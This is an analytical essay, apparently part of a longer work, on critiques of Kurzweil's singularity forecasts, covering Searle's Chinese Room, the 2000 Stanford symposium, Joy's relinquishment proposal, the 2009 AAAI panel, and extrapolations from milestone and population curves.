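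His main example was Deep Blue. It could examine 200 million positions a second and followed possible lines of play about twelve moves deep, counting both sides' moves. It scored each final position on some 8,000 factors and chose the move that led to the best score. Searle thought the real contest had been between Kasparov and a team of engineers. He argued that Deep Blue wasn't playing chess in the sense that Kasparov was, because its symbols could just as well have stood for dance steps.

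Searle supported this with a version of his Chinese Room argument from 1980. In this version, a man who doesn't know how to play chess is locked in a room. He receives symbols that mean nothing to him, looks them up in a rule book, and passes back the symbols it prescribes. He doesn't know that they describe positions and moves on a chessboard. If the rule book is good enough, he will win his games, and people outside will think he understands chess, even though he doesn't. A computer running the same program has no more to work with than the man does, so Searle concluded that the program can't give it any understanding either.

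Searle's general complaint was that Kurzweil confused simulating a process with duplicating it. Nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. He admitted that he couldn't prove a computer wasn't conscious, but he couldn't prove that about his chair either. He also accepted that an artificial brain might be conscious if it reproduced whatever causes consciousness in real brains, perhaps with a different chemistry. But he argued that shuffling symbols wouldn't guarantee consciousness, and that brain scientists had very little idea what would.

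Searle thought the word "intelligence" was a further source of confusion. A banknote's chemistry doesn't depend on what people think, but the paper is money only because people treat it as money. In his view, a calculator is good at arithmetic only in the same sense, because people read its electrical changes as sums. A forecast that machines will out-compute us therefore doesn't show that they will surpass us in anything mental. Searle also pointed out that Kurzweil had misstated the Church-Turing thesis, a basic idea in the theory of computation, as the claim that algorithms can solve every problem a human can. The actual thesis is that a Turing machine can solve any problem that has an algorithmic solution, which leaves open whether human thinking is algorithmic.

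Kurzweil's answer appeared in The New York Review of Books that May. He complained that Searle had ignored his main thesis, that engineers would learn how to organise computing power by studying the brain. He then argued that the man in the room is only the central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. In the same way, he wrote, he understands English although none of his neurons does. He answered the pizza example by saying that a well-designed artificial stomach could digest one. He was predicting a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, and pointed to implants that already replaced some of its functions in deaf people and people with Parkinson's disease.

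Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" could mean two things. His pocket calculator matches or beats him at producing answers, but it doesn't have the conscious thoughts he has while working them out. He also argued that if the man can't get from the symbols to their meanings, the whole system can't either, since it also has only symbols.

Moravec also wrote to the magazine. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999), he estimated that a person following the rules by hand would need about 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that Searle couldn't find the understanding in the man's head because it would lie in the changing patterns on a huge stack of paper. Moravec also tried to explain how a machine's experience could belong to the machine itself. People attribute beliefs and feelings to one another, and a machine that could do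 the same could attribute them to itself, whatever outside observers thought. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected that if a mind requires only the right interpretation, one could find a mind in the moving particles of a rock. Moravec accepted this but added that such interpretations would be too complicated for anyone to use.

Kurzweil's example of an artificial stomach supports Searle's argument more than his own. The stomach would digest a pizza because it contained something like acid and enzymes, which no program contains. But some simulations do seem to be the real thing. A computer that simulates a person adding 2 and 2 gets 4, and most people would say it has added them. The dispute depends on whether understanding is more like digestion or addition, and neither side had an argument the other had to accept. Moravec's appeal to self-attribution has the same problem,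 because Searle had already pointed out that he could program his computer to print "I am conscious".

Searle's argument matters a great deal for uploading. If he is right, a person who uploads and discards the body dies and leaves behind a convincing imitation. The argument matters much less for Good's intelligence explosion, which requires only that machines design better computers, whether or not they understand them, just as the man in the Chess Room wins his games without understanding chess.

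### Hofstadter's symposium at Stanford

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. One audience member, whose account appears in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put the crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel by inviting nobody who thought intelligence requires a biological brain, so none of the eight speakers considered machine intelligence impossible. They disagreed about how soon it would come and whether people should try to stop it.

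Hofstadter opened with David Cope's music program, whose pieces listeners had taken for the work of human composers. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), he described a "High IQ" route to destruction, in which intelligent machines take over the Earth, and a "Low IQ" route, in which tiny machines with no intelligence copy themselves until they have turned everything into "gray goo".

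Moravec agreed with Kurzweil's case for exponential growth in computing hardware but expected machine intelligence to develop from robots rather than brain scans. In his talk, transcribed at organism.earth, he recalled a robot cart at Stanford that in 1979 took about five hours to cross thirty metres of a cluttered room. By 2000, a computer running at a billion instructions a second could map its surroundings in three dimensions about once a second. He considered such a computer comparable to a guppy's brain. His estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain was lower than Kurzweil's because he assumed that one efficient piece of code could replace a few hundred neurons.

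Moravec planned to have a robot vacuum cleaner before 2010 that would map a house for itself. He thought general-purpose robots would have about the brainpower of a lizard, perhaps as early as 2010, and that ten years later they would learn from experience as a mouse does. Later generations would rehearse their actions in a simulated world and finally reason about that world. He expected all this to take thirty or forty years, with each generation paying for the next.

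John Holland, a pioneer of programs that evolve their own solutions, was unconvinced. He said that the problems a lizard faces are much more complicated than chess or Go, and that software was nowhere near doubling in effectiveness every 18 months. He compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which researchers had pursued for fifty years, spending billions, without good enough theory. Kurzweil had suggested that something like Moore's law also applied to software, but when Holland asked him about it, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

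John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming, in which programs compete and recombine, tried to measure the problem. He credited the brain with about 10¹² connections, each of which takes about a millisecond to process a piece of information:

10¹² × 10³ = 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Koza called that amount of work a brain-second. His evolving programs began to match human performance on particular problems when he gave them between one and three brain-seconds of computing. A computer doing a billion operations a second takes eleven and a half days to complete one brain-second. Koza's figure for the brain is twenty times lower than the one Kurzweil used a year later, which on Kurzweil's curve would bring the hardware about four years closer. Koza was discouraged by the amount of searching that each small skill required. Kurzweil answered that only one machine has to do the learning.

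Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, answered no to the symposium's question. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argues that new species rarely replace old ones and usually find their own niches. He expects most artificial minds to be as unlike ours as a calculator is, and nobody feels threatened by calculators. But humans are an exception to his rule about species, since we have wiped out many others by taking over their habitat.

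Frank Drake, who searched for radio signals from other civilisations, said that radio telescopes had for many years cost about as much per pound as hamburger, while electronics had become far cheaper. Astronomers were therefore replacing big dishes with many small ones linked by computers. Drake wasn't arguing against Kurzweil, but his example shows that Moore's law does little for the parts of a machine that aren't chips.

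### Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was frightened because he found Kurzweil's forecasts plausible. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, he traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil and Searle in a hotel bar in 1998. Before then, Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. When he wrote the essay, he expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 to be available by 2030.

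Joy compared three new dangers (engineered diseases, self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent robots) with the weapons of the 20th century. A country needs rare materials, a great deal of money and many skilled people to build a nuclear bomb. The new dangers would mainly require knowledge, so a small group might be able to create them. They could also multiply without further help. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, the research that leads to them. He was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons.

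Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, gave three reasons at Stanford against stopping research. He said that people wouldn't understand the dangers without it, that others with worse intentions would develop the technology anyway, and that the technology could save lives. Moravec added that every small improvement gives some company an advantage over its competitors, so the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero". He expected society to respond like an immune system, with a thousand times as many people working to defeat an engineered disease, if someone released one, as had worked on making it.

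Joy and Moravec both started from the fact that these technologies need no special materials. Joy concluded that they were too dangerous to develop, and Moravec concluded that nobody could prevent their development. Both may have been right. Moravec's comparison with an immune system depends on the defenders having time to respond. He also compared the new technologies to dynamite, which spreads because people can read how to make it. But someone has to make each stick of dynamite, whereas Joy feared things that would copy themselves.

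Holland preferred regulation, citing the bodies set up to deal with the dangers of nuclear weapons, and said the important thing was to avoid irreversible mistakes. Kurzweil mocked Joy by reading a fake press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software in case it did harm. The same audience member who estimated the crowd reported that Kurzweil conceded, towards the end of the afternoon, that completely unrestrained development was probably naive.

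### Lanier, Kurzweil and Brooks on software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, developed the complaint about software at length in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its adherents, he wrote, think that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. They also think that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and that Moore's law will make software better as well as faster. They expect computers to become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier asked readers to judge his answer to this last belief separately from his more philosophical objections to the others.

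Lanier answered that the believers had confused ideal computers with real ones. Real software "breaks before it bends", so one small error can bring down a large program, and programmers spend much of their time making old code work with new. He also suggested a reverse Moore's law, under which software becomes slower and more bloated as fast as processors improve. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but had to run all night to do the same.

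Part of the reason is mathematical. If a program compares every file with every other, twice as many files mean four times as much work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only a thousand times as many files in the same time. In some harder problems, each extra item doubles the work, and a millionfold increase in speed allows only about twenty more items. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome such problems without new intellectual achievements.

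He also doubted that software would improve itself. In every example he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He distrusted the Turing test because a computer can also pass it if people lower their standards. He thought this was already happening when Americans borrowed money they didn't need in order to improve credit ratings set by simple programs.

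Lanier's prediction for biotechnology was a kind of reply to Joy. Each company and laboratory was building software that couldn't exchange data with anyone else's, and he expected researchers to spend decades transferring the data by hand. He wrote that the result would be "a planet of helpdesks" if hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre.

Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a field by one's own daily frustrations. He compared Lanier to the biochemists of 1985, who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and couldn't believe anyone would finish in fifteen years. If the amount transcribed doubles every year, the job takes about fourteen years. On software, he gave figures from his own business, speech recognition.

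| Speech recognition package | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Training by the user | Three hours | Five minutes |

By this measure, a dollar bought ten thousand times as many words of vocabulary as it had sixteen years before. Most of that gain can't have come from better programming. Kurzweil estimated in the same reply that software development productivity doubles about every six years, which is roughly a sixfold gain over sixteen years. Faster chips and a much larger market must account for most of the rest. His estimate also supports Holland, since doubling every six years takes four times as long as doubling every 18 months.

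Kurzweil expected the software of a mind to be ready in 2030. At his rate, programmers would by then be nearly thirty times as productive as in 2001, while a dollar's worth of hardware, doubling in power every year, would be about five hundred million times as powerful. A thirtyfold improvement in productivity might not be enough to write a mind from scratch, which is why so much of his forecast depends on copying the brain.

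Kurzweil had better answers to some of Lanier's other points. He argued that the brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so human intelligence can't require methods whose workload grows unmanageably fast. He also argued that software for landing aircraft and monitoring hospital patients is complex and very rarely fails. Kurzweil had worked with neural networks and other methods in which a program adjusts itself to examples, and he pointed out that these can become more complex without the brittleness of hand-written rules. Today's language models are neural networks trained in this way, so he chose the right method.

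Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at MIT, took a position between the two. Kurzweil quotes his remark of September 2000 that Lanier "turns out to be a closet Searlean", meaning that Lanier simply assumed a computer couldn't have a mind. Brooks thought that people are machines, so he saw no reason in principle why engineers couldn't build machines with human abilities. But in *Nature* in 2001 he asked why robots and simulated creatures still seemed so much less alive than animals. He considered whether researchers lacked only computing power, but suspected they were missing some fundamental idea. In 2008 he wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that the singularity would be a period rather than an event. He expected machines to become more intelligent unevenly, one generation at a time, for ordinary economic reasons.

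### The poll at Dartmouth

In July 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the meeting that began their field. Attendees answered an informal poll of seven questions, including when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41 percent of respondents said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 percent said it would never happen. Kurzweil later recalled a consensus of 50 years, which made his colleagues sound more optimistic than they were in the poll.

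The poll is weak evidence, though. AI Impacts could not find out how many people took part, and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted that many participants were probably college students.

The question was also ambiguous. Its wording came from the conjecture, in the proposal for the 1956 meeting, that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Muehlhauser pointed out that some respondents may have taken this to include consciousness. Someone who expected machines to do every job within thirty years, but never to feel anything, might then have answered "never". Searle could have named an early date without contradicting his own view, because he argued that simulating a mind isn't enough to produce one.

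Five researchers who had been at the 1956 meeting gave differing forecasts for the next fifty years. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would have feelings of some kind by then without reaching the human level. Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination. Marvin Minsky said progress depended on a few bright people following their own ideas, and complained that too many students were going into business or law. Solomonoff still believed that really smart machines were not far off, and worried more about the politics of such powerful technology. Kurzweil made the same Turing test forecast he gave the AAAI Fellows that month, and many of those present disagreed.

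### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The best record of what leading AI researchers thought comes from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the association's president, led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and the philosopher Margaret Boden. None of them was a prominent advocate of the singularity.

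AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed, how that would affect society, and what researchers could do beforehand to improve the outcome. It cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and asked the panel to respond to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines. One group studied these long-term questions, another studied nearer-term problems, and a third studied law and ethics. Nineteen members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

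The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published their conclusions that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted to shift attention to the benefits of AI and to problems that researchers could work on now.

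The panel also called for more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms. The group on nearer problems recommended machines that could explain their reasoning, better privacy protection, and defences against criminals or hostile governments who might use AI to study people and attack them. The chairs wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used AI this way. The third group discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and whether machines should imitate feelings they don't have.

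These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure people. If researchers still had to work out what an intelligence explosion was, they couldn't have much confidence that it was unlikely. The group wanted scientists to explain why they were comfortable, but Horvitz and Selman don't give those reasons, estimate the probability of any outcome or say how many members dissented. Their report is good evidence that the panel was sceptical, but it contains hardly any argument for sharing that view.

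Horvitz and Selman come closest to giving a reason when they draw a comparison with the 1975 meeting. The biologists had needed to act urgently because they had just learned to alter genes and had halted some of their experiments. AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, and its researchers openly said the pace was somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and mentioned Kurzweil's book and the film based on it.

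Panel members presented their work on 15 July at an AI conference in Pasadena. The programme in IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) lists six speakers besides the two chairs. Ten days later, The New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), though the article reported that the researchers generally discounted superintelligence. They were more worried about criminals, lost jobs and robots that could kill on their own. Horvitz told the newspaper that over the previous five to eight years technologists had begun "replacing religion", with ideas that resembled the Rapture. Mitchell said he had arrived at Asilomar thinking that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He left wanting to speak out, chiefly about the amount of personal data that companies and governments were collecting.

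Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the report, still labelled as interim, in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* with two comments. In a friendly comment, Vinge agreed that AI research was only part of a much larger human effort, since the demand for better computing came from almost everywhere. He also agreed that tools that help people and machines work together were important, and he considered them, along with continued discussion, the best safeguard for a good outcome. He added that the singularity was unlike climate change, because most people would join in for happy reasons and nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness". He didn't respond to the panel's doubts about whether a singularity was coming.

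The other comment, by the AI researcher Itamar Arel, was more critical. He thought the panel's views reflected its members' frustration at the lack of a breakthrough in AI, and that one might still come soon. He mentioned deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as a promising idea from brain science. He warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

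Horvitz (2014) explains in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel became the model for a much longer study of AI's effects. By then, Selman was telling audiences in *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the urgency.

### Four kinds of objection

The objections from these ten years threaten different parts of Kurzweil's forecast.

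| Objection | Who pressed it | What it threatens | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program is not a mind | Searle, Lanier | Uploading and conscious machines | Machines that outperform people |
| Nobody knows how to write the software | Holland, Koza, Lanier, Brooks | The dates | Human-level AI at some later time |
| The evidence is too thin | Lanier, McDermott | Confidence in the curves | The possibility that they are right |
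| AI has broken its promises before | Members of the AAAI panel, in part | Trust in early dates | The arguments for this particular forecast |

Searle's objection doesn't combine easily with the one Holland and Brooks raised. Searle granted that engineers would produce the programs but denied that the programs would be minds, while Holland and Brooks thought the right machine could have a mind but doubted that anyone knew how to build it. Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain at least partly answers Holland, but it doesn't answer Searle, who would want to know whether the copy reproduced the causes of consciousness or only the behaviour.

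Lanier raised the objection about evidence in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asking whether Kurzweil had chosen the milestones that fitted his curve. Kurzweil replied that adding more points only made the exponential trends clearer, and challenged Lanier to find a calculating device from around 1901 that gave better value than one from 2001. This reply is convincing for computers, whose price and speed anyone can look up, but not for his longer history, in which someone has to decide whether writing or the wheel counts as a milestone. Jürgen Schmidhuber suspected that the way people remember the past could produce such a pattern by itself. McDermott's complaint in 2006 that Kurzweil had offered no proof was about the same weakness.

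The remaining objection comes from the field's history of failed predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Governments and companies cut spending on AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after earlier promises failed. Researchers who had lived through those cuts had good reason to avoid anyone who promised human-level AI by a particular year.

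The failed predictions are evidence that AI's enthusiasts tend to name dates that are too early. They also damaged careers and budgets. That damage is not evidence about what machines will be able to do, but it gave researchers a motive to sound sceptical in public, whatever they privately believed. The panel's report does not show how much each consideration mattered.

The sceptics, like Kurzweil, were extrapolating from the past. When Horvitz and Selman cited the disappointing pace of AI as a reason for calm, they assumed that the next few decades would be much like the last few. Kurzweil had warned against that assumption, but he still had to show that his own curves were more reliable.

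## Whether the growth curves support a singularity

Kurzweil supports his dates for the singularity with two kinds of curve. One plots historical milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer, and the other plots measurable quantities, such as the computing power a dollar buys. Both rise ever more steeply, but critics can question whether the acceleration in the milestones is real, and whether even real acceleration can be used to predict a date.

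### Milestones on a chart

Kurzweil's milestone chart has logarithmic scales on both axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line. When critics said he had picked events to suit his theory, he redrew the chart from fifteen lists made by other people, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Those points also fell near a straight line.

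If the line slopes at 45 degrees, the wait after each event is a fixed fraction c of the event's age. The events after one of age a therefore have ages (1 − c)a, (1 − c)²a, and so on. These ages shrink towards zero, so the events pile up at the date from which the chart counts backwards. Kevin Kelly made this point in 2006. A historian who drew the same kind of chart in an earlier century would have found history converging on his own lifetime.

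The slope does show that the listed events are sparser in the distant past, since evenly spaced events would give a flat line. But that could be because less happened then, or because the people who made the lists knew less about that period.

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, collected the milestone lists that Kurzweil used and became one of his sharper critics. Modis's own 2002 analysis shows how much depends on the weight given to each milestone. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the wait until the next milestone, and assumed that all his milestones were equally important. A milestone followed by a wait one-tenth as long must then have added ten times as much complexity. The steep rise in complexity therefore comes from the spacing of the dates and the assumption of equal importance. If the internet mattered less than the first animals,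 the recent end of the curve would be lower.

Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the same milestones. He preferred the S-curve, which implies that change is now near its fastest and will slow from here. In "The Singularity Myth" (2006) he argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of such curves for endless exponentials. Modis's forecast of a slowdown is no more reliable than Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity, since it depends on the same doubtful weights. If the same dates can support both forecasts, they can't be strong evidence for either.

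### Schmidhuber's Omega

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found an even neater pattern and then explained why he didn't trust it. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, began with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, and the theory of computation and the first working machines came about a century after that. The World Wide Web followed in 1990, after another half century. If the waits keep halving, the remaining ones add up to

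25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years,

and the series ends in 2040. Schmidhuber called this date Omega, after Teilhard.

He then extended the pattern to all of human history, using a lifetime of 80 years as his unit. His milestones fall at

2040 − 80 × 2ⁿ,

where n goes down by one each time. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006*, an essay on AI's past and future, added what he expected for 2020 and 2030.

| n | Years before 2040 | Date | Some of his milestones |
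|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40,960 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 8 | 20,480 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 7 | 10,240 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 6 | 5,120 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 5 | 2,560 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 4 | 1,280 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 3 | 640 | 1400 | Mongol empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 2 | 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines, flying machines |
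| 1 | 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
| 0 | 80 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
| −1 | 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, the web |
| −2 | 20 | 2020 | Many computers more powerful than a brain |
| −3 | 10 | 2030 | Perhaps runaway self-improving machines |

Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent", presumably of its distance from 2040. Several of his examples exceed that. The web appeared 50 years before 2040 instead of 40, an error of 25 percent. The first balloon flights, in 1783, are off by 20 percent, and the Reformation by 18 percent. Archaeologists have since found probable stone arrowheads in South Africa that are more than 60,000 years old, about three times the age his pattern requires for the bow.

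The pattern is also easier to satisfy than it looks. On a logarithmic timeline, windows of 10 percent on either side of his dates cover about 29 percent of history. If three candidate events were scattered at random along that timeline, the chance that at least one would land in a window is nearly two in three. Most of his entries have at least three candidates. The early language models could count as the event for 2020, although he had predicted only faster computers.

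He told his readers to treat the list with caution. He was born in 1963, didn't expect to live long past 2040 and very much wanted to see Omega, so he might be finding patterns that suited him. He suspected Kurzweil's sources of a similar bias, because the historians who wrote them were all alive at the same time.

To show how this could happen, he imagined a historian writing in 1525. Printing had reached the West in about 1444. Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the historian assumed that the gaps would go on halving, he would get

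48 + 24 + 12 + 6 + … = 96 years,

and would expect history to converge in 1444 + 96 = 1540. He would have observed only the first two gaps and invented the rest. He could have added other recent events that seemed momentous at the time and that most people have now forgotten.

Schmidhuber's explanation is that people, and perhaps whole societies, give equal space in memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. The period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period between four and eight. If we remember one great event from each such period, the remembered events will be spaced exactly as in his table, even if great events happened at a constant rate. He thought this might be why there have always been plenty of prophets who say the end is near. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, collected about 280 dated predictions of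 doomsday, the earliest from the first century, and doubted that her list was close to complete.

Memory alone would make history seem to converge on the writer's own day, so it doesn't fully explain a date 34 years ahead. One could test whether memory produces the apparent acceleration by comparing lists of milestones compiled in different centuries. If it does, later lists should converge on later dates, but if the acceleration is real, all the lists should converge on roughly the same date. Nobody seems to have done this systematically.

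### The population formula of 1960

The growth of the human population depends on how many people were alive, not on which events a historian finds important, so selective memory can't explain it. Population is therefore the best case for real acceleration over thousands of years. It is also the best example of how a forecast can fail when it assumes such acceleration will continue.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had a reason for their curve as well as a good fit. Most animals compete for food, so they multiply more slowly as they become more crowded. But people can talk to one another and cooperate. The three authors compared humanity to a single player in a game against nature, a player who gets stronger as the population grows. Their formula was

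N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles roughly every time the remaining time halves, which is the pattern in Schmidhuber's table. For 1960 the remaining time is 66.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, so N is 2.79 billion. For 2000 the formula gives 6.88 billion, and for 2020 it gives 26.6 billion.

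The table compares these results with real populations. The 1970 and 2000 figures are United Nations estimates from Population Matters' *World population*, and the others come from MakeMeChart's *World Population Growth*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Real population relative to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.03 | 9% higher |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 13% higher |
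| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 | 12% higher |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.32 | 6% higher |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 10% lower |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.84 | 70% lower |

For decades the formula seemed to do well, and if anything its predictions were too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms points out that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Both are describing the mid-1990s, when the formula's predictions, which had started below the real population, caught up with it and then quickly exceeded it.

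But the growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. Under the formula, the population grows at a rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which rises every year. The real rate peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). That was three years after the paper appeared, when the formula's rate was still about 1.6 percent. The real population therefore pulled further ahead of the formula for several years, even though its growth was already slowing. By 2020 the formula's rate was 14 percent a year. The real rate had fallen below 1 percent, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). The growth rate is a better test of whether a trend is still accelerating than the total, which can seem on track for thirty years after the acceleration has ended.

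The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for the possibility that they might choose to. That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then, so something close to the proposed cut happened without a world authority to impose it. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek all along. The exact day certainly was, as it was von Foerster's birthday, according to Cohen.

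The date of 13 November 2026 has now passed, with the world population at about 8.3 billion. The paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, but even with the date moved to the late end of that range and nothing else changed, the formula gives almost 15 billion people for 2020. The fitted date was also sensitive to small changes in the exponent. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve themselves, shows that a doomsday around 2100 with a slightly larger exponent fits reasonably well too.

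Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years. Few technological forecasts have a record like that, yet theirs broke down almost immediately, without population reaching any physical limit. A trend in computing could end the same way if people stop doing what sustains it.

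### S-curves and the complexity brake

The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which adds a limit L to exponential growth:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L).

When x is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. If k is 40 percent a year, x grows at 39.6 percent when it is a hundredth of its limit and at 36 percent when it is a tenth. Errors in the data could easily hide differences that small. But x takes only five and a half years to go from a tenth of the limit to half, where it grows at 20 percent. An excellent exponential fit to past data is therefore compatible with a slowdown that begins within a few years.

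Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, so continued exponential growth depends on successors arriving on time. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain science institute, questioned whether they would in "The Singularity Isn't Near," written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves for *Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that Kurzweil's law is not a law of physics and could stop holding. They also argued that faster hardware would not be enough without software to match, which would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works.

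Allen and Greaves thought this understanding would run into a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Allen and Greaves believed that evolution had shaped each structure in the brain for its own job, unlike the billions of identical parts in a computer's memory. Every new discovery would therefore reveal more that needed explaining. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near.

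Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He again argued that the genome is too small to describe a brain without a great deal of repetition. He also denied that software had stopped improving, citing a report to President Obama on a standard problem in production planning. In 1988 a computer would have needed 82 years to solve it, and by 2003 one needed about a minute, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

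The example is impressive because the algorithms doubled in efficiency about once a year for fifteen years, faster than the hardware did. It contradicts Holland's view that software hardly improves. But mathematicians could already state that problem exactly and solve it slowly, while Allen was talking about a problem that nobody could yet state. The genome argument addresses Allen's point more directly, but it doesn't show how soon people will understand the brain.

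There is good evidence that technological progress becomes harder to sustain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's law continued for so long because companies kept hiring more researchers.

Allen's complexity brake applied less well to AI than he expected. It slows people who need to understand a system before they can build one, and most AI companies found that they didn't need to. Engineers gave language models their abilities by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first working out how the brain produces such abilities. They still don't understand in detail how their own models produce them.

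### Aaronson and Szabo

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson liked Kurzweil's book and shared many of its hopes, saying he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to abolish disease and death. But *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008) rejects the book's optimism. Aaronson acknowledged that Kurzweil expected every exponential to level off eventually, but disagreed with him about what would happen before then. Kurzweil saw steady progress with a few interruptions, while Aaronson saw a few unlikely victories that war, stupidity or the exhaustion of natural resources could easily reverse. Aaronson also thought that progress in transport and energy had slowed.

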